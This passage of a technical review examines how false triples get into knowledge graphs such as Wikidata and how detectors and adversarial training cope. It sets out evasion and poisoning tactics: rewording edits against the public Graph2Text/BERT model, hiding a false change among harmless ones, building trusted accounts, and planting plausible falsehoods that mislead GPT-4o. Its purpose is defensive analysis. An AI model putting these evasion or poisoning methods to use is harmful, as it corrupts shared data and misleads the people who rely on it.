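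Graph2Text is now in production. Engineers had the full model running on LiftWing, Wikimedia's service for hosting models, by 24 November 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services to large users of Wikimedia content, had requested it. On the expert-labelled edits, an early version reached an AUC of only 0.899 because it prepared some inputs differently from the training data, such as by leaving out the edited entity's name and treating anonymous editors as having accounts zero days old. After corrections, its AUC was 0.934, the same as the research model's.

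The plan to run the service without GPUs was later dropped. About 12% of requests failed in the first load test reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Optimize revertrisk-wikidata inference service to achieve ~500ms latency target*. After software fixes and a move to two GPUs, the service handled about 42 requests a second with a median response time of 0.43 seconds, and 0.2% of requests failed.

A public stream of scores for new Wikidata edits went live on 15 July 2026, engineers reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. In a short sample, they had measured about five edits a second, with peaks of about 12. Any patrolling tool can use the stream, but it is unclear whether the filters Wikidata's patrollers use every day have switched from ORES.

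Some of the early failures depended on the content of the edit. One description mentioned "Plasmodium vivax P01", a strain of a malaria parasite. The program treated "P01" as a Wikidata property, tried to look it up and returned an error instead of a score. Engineers fixed this in early 2026, but in July certain properties were still causing occasional errors. The engineers handled these as ordinary bugs, but an attacker could use one to keep an edit from being scored. Patrolling tools should therefore send unscored edits to a person.

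### Why results on vandalism may not carry over to attackers

Reverts record only the damage that someone noticed. Sarabadani and colleagues checked samples of edits by editors without trusted status. Of 100 reverted edits, 68 were vandalism and another 24 were damaging but made in good faith. Of 98 unreverted edits, one was vandalism and three were damaging. Since there were 21,838 unreverted edits and only 622 reverted ones, these rates imply that patrollers missed about 890 harmful edits and caught about 570. The estimate of missed edits is very rough because it rests on four edits, but it suggests that "99% of vandalism" may be 99% of a number much smaller than the true total. A false triple that gets past patrollers also enters the training data as an example of a good edit.

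Most vandals also make little effort to deceive. When Sarabadani and colleagues were designing ORES, Wikidata's editors reported patterns such as changing a person's gender or date of birth and replacing a picture with an unrelated one. A careful attacker would choose a plausible falsehood. A language model would probably rate some of the edits in the previous section as unusual, such as (Despacito, anthem, Bulgaria), the decoy based on symmetry. But deleting a triple that repeats another in reverse could pass for tidying up. Additions also start with an advantage, because 11% of insertions in the Graph2Text data were in reverted edits, compared with 35% of removals.

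Graph2Text's code, training data and trained model are all public, so an attacker can also test a draft edit in private and reword it until its score is low enough to avoid detection. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge this risk and accept it for the sake of openness and outside review. Neither they nor Sarabadani and colleagues report tests with adaptive attacks, so their results cannot show how either detector would perform against someone trying to evade it.

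The design has several weaknesses. For example, averaging the scores lets an attacker hide one bad change among good ones. If BERT gives a false anthem a score of 0.9 and nine harmless changes in the same edit 0.05 each, the average is 0.135. The files for the live version also include the highest score for each type of change, which would expose the bad change if the second classifier uses those scores.

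The published version also ignores changes to qualifiers and ranks. A rank marks which of several values Wikidata prefers, and many queries return only the preferred one. An attacker could therefore promote an outdated value without changing any of the text given to BERT. The second classifier would still have information about the editor, but a patient attacker can defeat that check by registering an account, making harmless edits for a few months and then adding the false triple. Dropping the editor features would remove the benefit of waiting but reduce accuracy, as described above.

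The training labels are another possible target. Graph2Text learns from reverts in general, and its developers recommend retraining it every month. Someone who kept reverting good edits of one kind might gradually train it to flag them, although the filter for edit wars would remove some of these reverts. The WSDM Cup organisers counted only rollbacks, which only privileged editors can perform. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues say this protects the labels from manipulation by everyone else, but they estimate that the labels missed about 800,000 cases of vandalism.

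### Edit rights, references, delays and rollback

Edit rights already reduce patrollers' work more than any classifier does. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, 97.3% of Wikidata edits in June 2026 came from bots, administrators or trusted editors, and the software automatically marks these as patrolled. At five edits a second, that leaves about 11,700 edits a day for people to check.

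The evidence suggests this trust is mostly justified. In Sarabadani and colleagues' sample, other editors had reverted 0.26% of trusted editors' edits and 2.77% of ordinary edits by everyone else. A hand check of 100 reverted edits by trusted editors found no vandalism. But an attacker who earns trusted status, or takes over a trusted account or a bot, skips the queue. Bots are especially attractive to attackers because thousands of edits from a bot look normal.

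Fixed rules catch some of the rest. Wikidata's Abuse Filter tags edits that match patterns written by administrators, such as a new user removing something. In the data that Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues analysed, 69% of the vandalism matched no rule. The rules also varied widely in accuracy. Of the edits tagged "possible vandalism", 66% were vandalism, compared with only 2% of those tagged for removing a person's gender.

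Wikidata asks editors to give reliable sources for statements. Strictly requiring sources would make a false triple more work to add, but it would stop an attacker only if someone checked that the source supports the statement. Sarabadani and colleagues cite doubts that volunteers will ever be able to check all of Wikidata this way, and they do not measure whether references deter vandals. Software can easily check that a reference is present, but an attacker can cite a real page that says something else, or publish a page to cite.

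Delaying publication gives patrollers time to act before readers see an edit, but it can discourage contributors. Sarabadani and colleagues cite a Wikipedia study which found that hiding new articles in a drafting area substantially reduced editors' overall productivity. A company that imports Wikidata could instead delay edits only in its own copy, which would leave editors unaffected. Research on Freebase offers some support for this. It labelled additions low-quality if someone deleted them within four weeks, and a manual check of 200 triples found the labels about 89% accurate. A four-week delay would also hold back true news, so it suits a person's birthplace better than a country's president. It would not stop a false triple that nobody notices.

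Rollback lets a privileged editor undo someone's latest run of edits to an entry in one step. In Sarabadani and colleagues' data, it accounted for 63% of the reverts they attributed to vandalism. Its value depends on how quickly someone spots the damage, and even an imperfect detector helps with that. Sarabadani and colleagues cite a Wikipedia study that found that when automated detection tools went offline, patrollers took longer to revert vandalism and readers viewed the damaged articles twice as often.

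## Finding false triples already in the graph

A company that downloads or buys a knowledge graph often gets no record of who added which triple. The detectors in the previous section can't work without this edit history. The remaining evidence is the triple itself, the triples around it and what outside sources record about the same fact.

### Signals inside the graph

The easiest signal to compute is the triple's score under an embedding model. An analyst can train TransE on the graph, compute every triple's miss distance and inspect the triples that fit worst. ROAR, a study of attacks on knowledge-graph reasoning covered in the next section, tried removing the worst-fitting facts as a defence.

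Paths between the two entities are another signal. If the author of "Mila Rodino" was born in Bulgaria, the path through him supports the triple (Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino). *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes an early method, KL, that gives less weight to paths through generic entities, identified by their many links. "Europe" is linked to a large part of the graph, so a path through it is weak evidence for any one triple. A later version, KL-REL, also uses how similar in meaning the relations along the path are to the relation in the triple.

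*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) describes a more elaborate path method, PTrustE. The method lists all paths between a triple's head and tail. For each pair of adjacent triples on a path, it multiplies a local score, based on how well their entities and relations go together, by a global score computed from their vectors. A recurrent neural network turns the sequence of products into a score for the path, and the triple gets the score of its best path. An attacker who can add several triples could therefore add a false fact along with a path that supports it.

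Types and logical rules catch cruder errors. A person is a better answer than a book to the query (?, born in, Hawaii). TransT, another method in the survey, turns this into a number by comparing the types of the head and tail with the relation:

TT(h, r, t) = (1/Z) Σᵢ exp(−d(hᵢ, r, tᵢ))

Here hᵢ and tᵢ are a pair of types, d measures how badly the pair fits the relation, and Z rescales the sum. With a single pair and Z = 1, a good fit (d = 0.1) gives 0.90 and a bad fit (d = 3) gives 0.05. TransT adds a similar value for the entities' text descriptions. It then multiplies each triple's training loss by the weighted total, so doubtful triples have less influence on the vectors.

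A type check would catch (Bulgaria, anthem, Mount Everest) but not (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito), because "Despacito" is a song. A rule that each country has one anthem would flag Bulgaria if the graph listed both "Despacito" and the real anthem, but it wouldn't show which was wrong. In this case the vandal replaced the real anthem, so there was no conflict for the rule to detect.

None of these signals can reveal a deletion, because the deleted triple is no longer there to score. This is a serious gap, since single deletions did far more harm than single additions on WN18RR. Comparing the graph with an older copy would show what is missing.

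### ADKGD, a detector with two views of each triple

*ADKGD* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines how well a triple fits on its own with how well it agrees with neighbouring triples. The detector processes each triple in two ways, called views. In the entity view, a recurrent network reads the head, relation and tail in both directions and outputs an adjusted vector for each. In the triplet view, a similar network compresses the whole triple into one vector.

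The program then collects the triple's neighbours, which are the triples with the same head and those with the same tail. In each view, it computes a weighted average of each group, giving more weight to neighbours that resemble the triple. The final anomaly score is

score = α(f₁ + f₂) + (1 − α) · ½(s₁ + s₂)

The first term, f₁, is the TransE miss distance computed from the entity view's three vectors, and a small neural network computes f₂ from the triplet view's vector. s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the head's neighbours are to the tail's neighbours in each view, and α sets the balance. A higher score means that the triple is more likely to be false. Training fits the vectors to this sum, so the network can adapt to the sign of the similarity terms, even though adding a similarity to an anomaly score seems backwards.

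Training combines two losses. The margin loss pushes the scores of the graph's triples below those of random false ones, as in TransE. (The printed formula has the two terms the wrong way round, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The consistency loss ties the two views together. It treats each view's scores as a probability distribution and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

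KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

Suppose the entity view gives two triples shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the triplet view gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is about 0.19, and it would be zero if the views agreed. The program adds the same penalty for the two groups of neighbours. A weight β then balances the losses:

L = (1 − β) · L_margin + β · L_consistency

On WN18RR, precision averaged over five list lengths was 0.65 with the triplet view alone, 0.71 with both views, and 0.74 with both views and the consistency loss.

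Wu and colleagues tested ADKGD on six graphs, including FB15k-237, WN18RR and part of NELL, a graph that software extracted from web pages. In the main test, 5% of the triples were false. The table shows what share of the highest-scoring triples were false. ADKGD takes its entity view from CAGED, an earlier detector. CCA also uses text.

| Detector | FB15k, top 1% | FB15k, top 5% | WN18RR, top 1% | WN18RR, top 5% |
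|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.581 | 0.331 |
| CAGED | 0.927 | 0.656 | 0.847 | 0.482 |
| ADKGD | 0.951 | 0.659 | 0.943 | 0.560 |
| CCA | 0.964 | 0.709 | 0.967 | 0.660 |

A perfect detector would score 1 in every column. ADKGD's 0.560 in the last column means that 44% of the triples it listed were correct and that it missed 44% of the false ones. CCA did better on both graphs, although ADKGD's abstract claims better results than the state of the art. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that text helps find errors that the graph's structure does not reveal.

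Some of the other figures are unreliable. On Kinship, a small graph of family relations, ADKGD's reported precision is 0.555 for the top 4% and 0.659 for the top 5%. Even if every triple in the extra 1% were false, the precision for the top 5% could not exceed 0.644.

### How training on a poisoned graph hides the false triple

Like TransE, ADKGD treats every triple in the graph as correct during training, including the false ones it is supposed to find. As a result, it learns to rate a planted triple as more plausible.

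The simplified TransE from earlier shows how much this helps the attacker. Suppose an entity has n true triples that all fit at **m**, and the attacker adds k false ones that all fit at **b**. The entity moves to (n**m** + k**b**)/(n + k), and each false triple's miss distance shrinks from ‖**b** − **m**‖ to

‖**b** − **m**‖ · n/(n + k)

A single false triple keeps 97% of its original miss distance if the entity has 37 true triples, and 80% if it has four. With four true and four false triples, the false ones keep half their original distance, and the true ones miss by the same amount. A fifth false triple would make the false ones fit better than the true ones. A new entity invented by the attacker has no true triples, so its first false triple fits perfectly.

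The score can still be useful. TransE was trained on the poisoned graphs in the table, and 76% of the triples in its most suspicious 1% on FB15k were false. Random errors conflict with the true triples around them and rarely support one another, so the model can't fit them all. An attacker, however, can choose edits that support one another.

One partial remedy is to score each batch of triples with a model trained on the rest of the graph. This stops a false triple from raising its own score, but supporting triples in other batches still raise it. Training on a trusted older copy of the graph avoids this problem, although facts that have become true since then may look wrong.

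### Filters that clean the graph before training

Some methods remove suspicious triples before the final model trains on the graph. *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to increase a reward. Each relation has its own program, called an agent, that goes through the relation's triples and keeps or drops each one. The agent decides using the triple's vectors and the average vectors of the heads and tails it has kept so far. Agents for similar relations share some of their parameters.

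An embedding model trains on the triples that remain, and its scores determine the agent's reward:

R = (average score of the kept triples) + α · (share of triples kept)

Without the second term, the agents kept only a few high-scoring triples and dropped most of the true ones.

An example shows how this circularity affects the reward. Suppose a relation has two true triples with scores of −0.5 and −0.6 and a false one with a score of −4, and α is 1. Keeping all three gives a reward of −1.7 + 1 = −0.7, while dropping the false one gives −0.55 + 0.67 = 0.12, so the agent learns to drop it. But if the embedding model has already trained on the false triple and raised its score to −0.8, keeping all three gives −0.63 + 1 = 0.37, which is more than 0.12, so the agent learns to keep it.

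Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the filter improved four embedding models, including TransE and DistMult, on noisy graphs. Sharma and colleagues warn that it could remove many triples, including correct ones. They also describe NoiGAN, in which one network learns to generate false triples and another learns to distinguish them from true ones. The generated triples are meant to be harder to detect than random errors. But NoiGAN chooses its examples of true triples by confidence score, so a well-supported false triple could be among them.

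### Rare falsehoods in a large graph

Precision also depends on how common false triples are. Wu and colleagues raised the share of false triples in several versions of NELL from 5% to 10% and then 15%, and ADKGD's average precision in the top 5% rose from 0.66 to 0.91 and then 0.97. More false triples make it easier for any detector to fill a list with them, though Wu and colleagues interpret the rise as robustness to noise.

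Let π be the share of triples that are false, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of good triples it wrongly flags. Then

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If 5% of a graph's triples are false and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones, 83% of its flags are right. If an attacker has instead planted 10,000 false triples in a graph of 100 million, the same detector catches 9,500 of them but also flags 999,900 good ones, so only 0.94% of its flags are right. At one minute per flag, someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check all 1,009,400. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good triple in 10,500.

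Flagging only ADKGD's top 1% on WN18RR is a much more cautious setting. That 1% contained 18.8% of the false triples and about 0.06% of the good ones. At those rates, the list for the larger graph would have about 62,000 triples, of which 1,880 (3%) would be planted.

The calculation also assumes that the other 99,990,000 triples are true, and in real graphs many are not. Niu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26% of NELL's triples, or roughly 600,000, are wrong. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples extracted from the language model GPT-4.1. An automated check of 1,000 triples judged 19.5% of them false, and a manual check of 100 judged 14% false. At those rates, a graph this size would contain at least 1,400 ordinary errors for each of the 10,000 planted triples. A perfect error detector would flag the ordinary errors along with the planted triples, so someone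 looking for sabotage would also need to know which answers an attacker might want to change.

Using two detectors in sequence can help a lot. If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the 1,009,400 flagged triples, about 19,000 flags would remain, and 47% of them would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely for two embedding models trained on the same poisoned graph.

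### Language models and outside sources

Language models can provide more independent evidence because they have learned from text outside the graph. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) presents a detector in which several language-model agents judge a triple. The detector counts a triple as incorrect if the head or tail does not fit the relation, as in (Harvard University, is located in, New York). For context, it also uses the other triples that contain the head or tail. An attacker who can edit the graph can change that context.

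*GraphMERT* (2025) instead checks medical triples against the text they came from. Given a triple and its source passage, a language model judges whether the passage supports the triple and whether the triple makes logical sense. A separate prompt lists triples without their sources and asks whether each is valid ("yes", "no" or "maybe"). The check against the source can catch extraction errors, but it would pass a false triple extracted from a sentence an attacker planted, because the source supports it.

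Looking for other sources addresses this weakness. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) checks samples from a graph of 38 million triples against web search snippets. A human judge labelled 2.0% of 200 triples false, while a language model with web search labelled 0.5% of 1,000 false. The model may have missed some errors, but the human figure rests on only four false triples. In the *GPTKB v1.5* checks, by contrast, the automated judge found more false triples than the manual one. Neither study planted known false triples, so neither shows what share of them such a check would catch.

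Web evidence is also less independent than it looks if other sites have copied the graph. A false value from Wikidata could then appear to have several sources. Facts in a company's private graph may have no public source.

### Tests on falsehoods that someone designed

Random errors are a poor substitute for an attacker's edits. Moncla, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *SERAG*, ran a more demanding test on 34,064 triples about political events in the news. They had GPT-4.1 write implausible events for each day using only entities and relations from that day's data, so that unfamiliar names could not reveal which triples were false. The false triples made up 10% of the test set.

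Their detector, SERAG, computes two scores. To get the first, it turns the text labels of the head, relation and tail into vectors and scores them with a small neural network. To get the second, it combines each entity's vector with those of its neighbours and computes a miss distance as in TransE. It then rescales the two scores and averages them.

Moncla and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which a random ranking would score about 0.10 here. SERAG scored 0.321, and an adapted version of CCA scored 0.145. When the detectors were trained on earlier days and tested on later ones, SERAG scored 0.258 and CCA scored 0.142. CCA had a precision of at least 96% in its top 1% on the standard benchmarks FB15k and WN18RR, but that performance did not carry over to this data.

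The comparison favours SERAG, which trained on labelled examples of GPT-4.1's false triples, while CCA did not. CCA also normally uses descriptions of entities, but this graph has only names. No expert checked that the generated events were false. The test was also easier than detecting a real attack, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to write implausible events, whereas an attacker would want plausible ones. SERAG also took its information about neighbours from a graph without any of the generated false triples, which a defender may not have.

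AURA is designed to protect graphs from theft, but it also provides a test with plausible falsehoods. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose that owners plant false triples in their own graphs so that stolen copies give wrong answers. Every entity and triple carries an encrypted tag that marks it as real or false. The owner's system has the key and filters out the false ones before they reach a language model.

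To choose where to plant them, AURA looks for the smallest set of entities such that every triple contains at least one of them. For each of these entities, it generates two kinds of falsehood:

- A link prediction model supplies wrong answers that it ranks highly.
- A language model invents a similar entity, and AURA gives it copies of all the real entity's triples.

AURA then plants the candidate that changes a question-answering system's answers the most. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the planted triples caused GPT-4o to answer incorrectly 94.7% of the questions it had previously got right.

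Wang and colleagues then tried four ways of finding the 252,145 triples they had planted in MetaQA's graph.

| Method | What it checks | Planted triples found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | Consistency in meaning | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structure and meaning together | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the original graph | Miss distance | 19.8% |

Even after the TransE cleaning, 82.3% of the previously right answers were still wrong.

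TransE had never trained on the planted triples, so circularity cannot explain its result. More likely, AURA's link prediction model had selected false triples that embedding models score as plausible. An attacker could select triples the same way with a surrogate model. It is unclear how the test scored triples with invented entities, since a model trained on the original graph has no vectors for those entities.

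Wang and colleagues do not give false-alarm rates alongside their detection rates, which makes the detection rates hard to interpret. A lower threshold would have removed more planted triples, but also more true ones. MetaQA's original graph has only about 135,000 triples, so the planted ones outnumber the real ones. This puts methods that look for unusual triples at a disadvantage, and an attacker who can make only a few edits could not create the same conditions.

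None of the four methods uses a language model to check the facts. Doing so might work well on MetaQA, because facts about films are public. Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes gave a film's true release year instead of the planted false one, although they were told to use only the retrieved text. The researchers expect this to happen less with private graphs, whose facts the models were not trained on.

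## Adversarial training and what it protects against

Detectors miss some false triples, so it would help to have models that still answer correctly when part of the graph is wrong. Adversarial training aims to produce such models by attacking the model at each training step and then adjusting it to withstand the attack. For images, it is one of the few defences that have held up over the years, as Gosch, Geisler and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Knowledge graph researchers use the term for several different methods, most of which offer little or no protection against poisoning.

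### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the loss L on the graph G. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimise the loss on the worst graph an attacker could make from G:

min_θ max_{G′ ∈ B(G)} L(θ, G′)

B(G) is the set of graphs that the attacker can produce within the edit budget, such as all graphs that differ from G in at most ten triples.

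Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on the original graph and 1.5 on the worst permitted edited version, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training would select A, while adversarial training would select B, which lowers the worst-case loss by 0.9 but raises the loss on the original graph by 0.2.

Searching all of B(G) is infeasible, so training programs approximate the search. They attack the current model, train it for one step on the attacked graph, and repeat with the updated model.

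### Two difficulties with triples

An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter and use the gradient of the loss to find which slight changes do the most harm. A triple is either in the graph or not, so someone attacking a knowledge graph has to search among whole triples, or find the most harmful small change to the vectors and then look for triples that would produce it. FB15k-237 allows about 50 billion different triples, and far more pairs of edits.

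Timing is a more serious difficulty. The objective above assumes that the attacker changes the graph after training, but a poisoner changes it before. The poisoner's problem is

max_{G′ ∈ B(G)} L_target(θ*(G′)), where θ*(G′) = argmin_θ L(θ, G′)

Here θ*(G′) is the set of parameters learned by training on the poisoned graph, and L_target is the loss on the answers under attack. Evaluating a single candidate edit exactly therefore takes a full training run. A defender would have to find a training procedure that does well under the worst poisoning, so each step of the defender's search would require running the attacker's whole search.

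Adversarial training also requires the correct label for the altered input. A picture of a cat with a few changed pixels is still a picture of a cat. But if the program adds (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito) to the graph and trains on it as usual, the model learns a falsehood. If the program labels the triple as false, it has only made another negative sample. A company that receives an already poisoned graph does not have the clean graph G, so it can only simulate further edits on top of the attacker's.

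The methods that share the name avoid these difficulties by giving the adversary something else to change.

| What the adversary changes | What the training aims at | Protection against a triple planted before training |
|---|---|---|
| The false triples used as negative samples | More accurate link prediction | None intended |
| Vectors inserted into a logical rule | Predictions that obey the rule | None intended |
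| The vectors of real entities | Tolerance of small shifts in the vectors | Slight at best |
| The edges that a trained model reads | Tolerance of edits made after training | None |
| The evidence in a query | Tolerance of misleading queries | None |

### Harder negative samples

Random negative samples are often too easy. Once a model ranks Mount Everest far below every song as Bulgaria's anthem, training on the false triple (Bulgaria, anthem, Mount Everest) no longer improves it. Adversarial negative sampling concentrates on false triples that the model still scores highly.

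*KBGAN* (2017) uses two embedding models. The generator picks false triples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs with Adversarial Learning Framework*, Zeng, Liu and Zheng (2020) use a generator that creates false triples instead of choosing them. The generator takes two parts of a triple and produces a vector for the third, which need not belong to any entity in the graph. After training, the generator can fill gaps in the graph and the discriminator can classify triples as true or false.

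RotatE, an embedding model that treats each relation as a rotation, does without a second model. The program draws negatives at random and gives more weight to those that the model currently scores highest. This is called self-adversarial weighting. If the negatives for one real triple have scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight of the i-th is

wᵢ = exp(αsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αsⱼ)

where α sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With s⁺ as the real triple's score and σ as a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

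−log σ(s⁺) − Σᵢ wᵢ log σ(−sᵢ)

With α = 1 and three negatives scored −1, −3 and −5, the weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Equal weighting would give each 0.33.

In *How Many and How Much?*, Moon and Ko (2026) compared these methods with their own, RADAR. The table shows the MRR for two models. The KBGAN figures come from earlier publications, which did not cover YAGO3-10, an extract from YAGO.

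| Graph and model | Random negatives | KBGAN | Self-adversarial weights | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.205 | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.259 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.428 | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.460 |
| YAGO3-10, TransE | 0.412 | – | 0.503 | 0.518 |
| YAGO3-10, DistMult | 0.363 | – | 0.466 | 0.530 |

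Self-adversarial weighting beat random negatives in every comparison, by as much as 0.10 on YAGO3-10. KBGAN did worse than random negatives on WN18RR, probably because the random baseline used newer code and settings.

RADAR addresses the side effect of negative sampling mentioned earlier, that some of the "false" triples are really true. The risk is greatest when a query already has many known answers, since it is then likely to have more. RADAR therefore draws fewer negatives for such queries:

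N = N_max · (d_min/d)^γ

Here d is the number of known answers, d_min is the smallest such number in the graph, and γ controls how quickly the number of negatives falls as d grows. If N_max is 256, d_min is 1 and γ is 1, a query with one known answer gets 256 negatives and a query with 16 known answers gets 16 negatives. Moon and Ko report that RADAR drew over 90% fewer true facts as negatives than methods that use a fixed number of negatives. They counted a negative as true if it appeared in the validation or test set.

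These experiments measured accuracy and efficiency, not resistance to attack. Judging by the formulas, harder negatives could even help an attacker. The Bulgaria vandal replaced the real anthem, Mila Rodino, with Despacito, so a model trained on the vandalised graph would treat (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito) as real. The program never draws triples in the graph as negatives, so it would not lower that triple's score. But it could draw the missing triple (Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino). If other triples still make the real anthem look plausible, self-adversarial weighting would give it most of the weight, like the negative scored −1 in the example, and training would lower the right answer's score the most. RADAR would not prevent this, because a query with one known answer gets the full number of negatives.

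### Vectors that break a rule

Embedding models score each triple separately, so their predictions can contradict one another. A model might give high scores to (cat, is a, feline) and (feline, is a, animal) but a low one to (cat, is a, animal). *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train models against such contradictions.

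The designer supplies a rule, such as "if x is a y and y is a z, then x is a z". The method scores the premises together by taking the lower of their two scores and compares the result with the score of the conclusion:

inconsistency = max(0, φ(premises) − φ(conclusion))

If the premises score 0.9 and 0.8 and the conclusion scores 0.3, the inconsistency is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An adversary then looks for vectors for x, y and z that make this number as large as possible, and the model learns to reduce it:

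min_θ max_S [L_facts(θ) + α · inconsistency(θ, S)]

S is the adversary's choice of vectors, L_facts is the usual loss on the graph's triples, and α sets how strictly training enforces the rule. The vectors need not belong to real entities, but they must have the same length as real ones or lie in the same range. This makes the search continuous, so the adversary can follow the gradient. For several models, Minervini and colleagues found the worst vectors with a formula. The computation needed to enforce a rule also does not grow with the number of entities.

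Earlier methods checked rules on randomly chosen entities, many of which already satisfied the rules, so the model learned little. Minervini and colleagues report better link prediction on WN18 and on FB122, another extract from Freebase. They describe the trained model as more robust, meaning that its predictions contradict each other less.

The effect of poisoning on such a model would depend on the edit. If an attacker deletes (cat, is a, animal), the two premises and the rule should keep its score high. This could weaken the attack of Zhao and colleagues, which deletes triples that reliable rules imply. But if an attacker plants (feline, is a, vehicle), the same rule spreads the error by raising the score of (cat, is a, vehicle). Both effects follow from the objective, but they still need testing on poisoned graphs.

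### Small shifts in the vectors

Another way around the discreteness of triples is to let the adversary move an entity's vector by a small amount **δ**, of length at most ε:

min_θ max_{‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε} L(**h** + **δ**, **r**, **t**)

For TransE, the worst shift has a simple form. Moving **h** directly away from the point where the triple fits raises a real triple's miss distance from d to d + ε, and no shift of that length can raise it further. For a false triple, the worst shift lowers the miss distance from d′ to d′ − ε (as long as d′ is at least ε). If the adversary can shift the two separately, the margin loss becomes

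max(0, γ + (d + ε) − (d′ − ε)) = max(0, (γ + 2ε) + d − d′)

For TransE, this form of adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with the margin increased by 2ε. If a real triple has d = 0.5, a false one has d′ = 2 and the margin is 1, ordinary training gives zero loss and makes no update for the pair. With ε = 0.5, the margin becomes 2 and the loss is 0.5, so training pushes the false triple further away.

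In the simplified model from earlier, a larger margin could protect against poisoning, because a right answer stays first if its lead is more than twice the distance that an edit moves the head. The false anthem moved a country with four triples by 1, so the lead would need to be more than 2. Training with ε = 1 and γ = 1 aims for a lead of 3.

This works only if the falsehood is absent during training. If the planted triple is in the graph, the program treats it as real and tries to give "Despacito" the same lead of 3 over its rivals. The units matter too. If nothing limits the length of the vectors, training can meet the larger margin by making all of them longer, and a false triple then moves the entity proportionally further. What the method does cover is a small change to finished vectors, for instance by someone who tampers with a stored file. (Training with random instead of worst-case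 shifts is a separate technique and can lead to provable guarantees.)

*Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaKG, a recommender that learns about users and items from a graph of which users chose which items and a knowledge graph about the items. AdaKG applies small adversarial shifts to measure how stable the information from the first graph is for each user or item. Where that information is unstable, AdaKG relies more on the knowledge graph. Information about an item can be unstable because few people have chosen it or because those who did have little in common.

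Park and colleagues report strong accuracy on four datasets. With this design, a false triple would probably have the most influence on recommendations for unstable users and items, so an attacker promoting a new product would start with an advantage.

### Edges that change after training

Structural adversarial training comes closest to the original objective, because the adversary adds and deletes edges. It suits graph neural networks, which compute predictions about an entity from its features and those of its neighbours. Because these networks use the graph for each prediction, someone can attack them by changing edges after training. This kind of attack doesn't apply to TransE and DistMult, which don't use the graph at prediction time.

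Gosch and colleagues examined why earlier experiments of this type had given misleading results. The task was to classify nodes, such as assigning a topic to each paper in a citation network. These networks have only one type of edge, so the findings apply to knowledge graphs by analogy.

One problem was that the training graph already contained the test nodes. The attacker then changed edges, and the model had to label the same nodes correctly. A model could pass this test perfectly by storing the clean graph and ignoring any graph it received later. Gosch and colleagues prove that this is an optimal solution to the min-max problem in that setting, even though the model learns nothing about resisting attacks.

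The earlier studies combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model guesses labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those guesses. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model had already learned labels for them that were guessed from the clean graph. On Cora, a standard citation network, most of the reported robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training added little, and without self-training it sometimes reduced robustness.

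A more flexible network became almost perfectly robust on Cora after training against an adversary with a budget equal to 100% of the edges. It had learned to ignore the edges and memorize the label for each node's features. An embedding model could not do this, since it usually has no information about an entity except its triples.

The edit budgets were also unrealistic. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, changing 5% of the edges means 798 changes, but the average node has only 5.68 edges. The adversary could therefore replace all the neighbours of many nodes, and the nodes' original labels may then no longer be right. Percentage budgets for knowledge graphs have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues' 10% budget allows about 8,700 edits to WN18RR, around 2,000 times the number of triples that the average entity appears in.

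Gosch and colleagues corrected these problems by changing the data, the attack and the networks. They kept the test nodes out of training. They limited the number of changes around each node as well as in the whole graph, and built an attack that respects both limits. They also used networks that learn how much weight to give neighbours one step away, two steps away and so on, so training can reduce the influence of the connections the adversary exploits. After this training, one such network lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack on Cora-ML as it did after standard training.

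This is good evidence that structural training can work against edits made after training, but such training does not help when the false triples are in the training data. It would suit a fraud detector that is trained on a checked graph and then receives new, unchecked triples every day.

### ROAR: misleading a system that answers multi-hop questions

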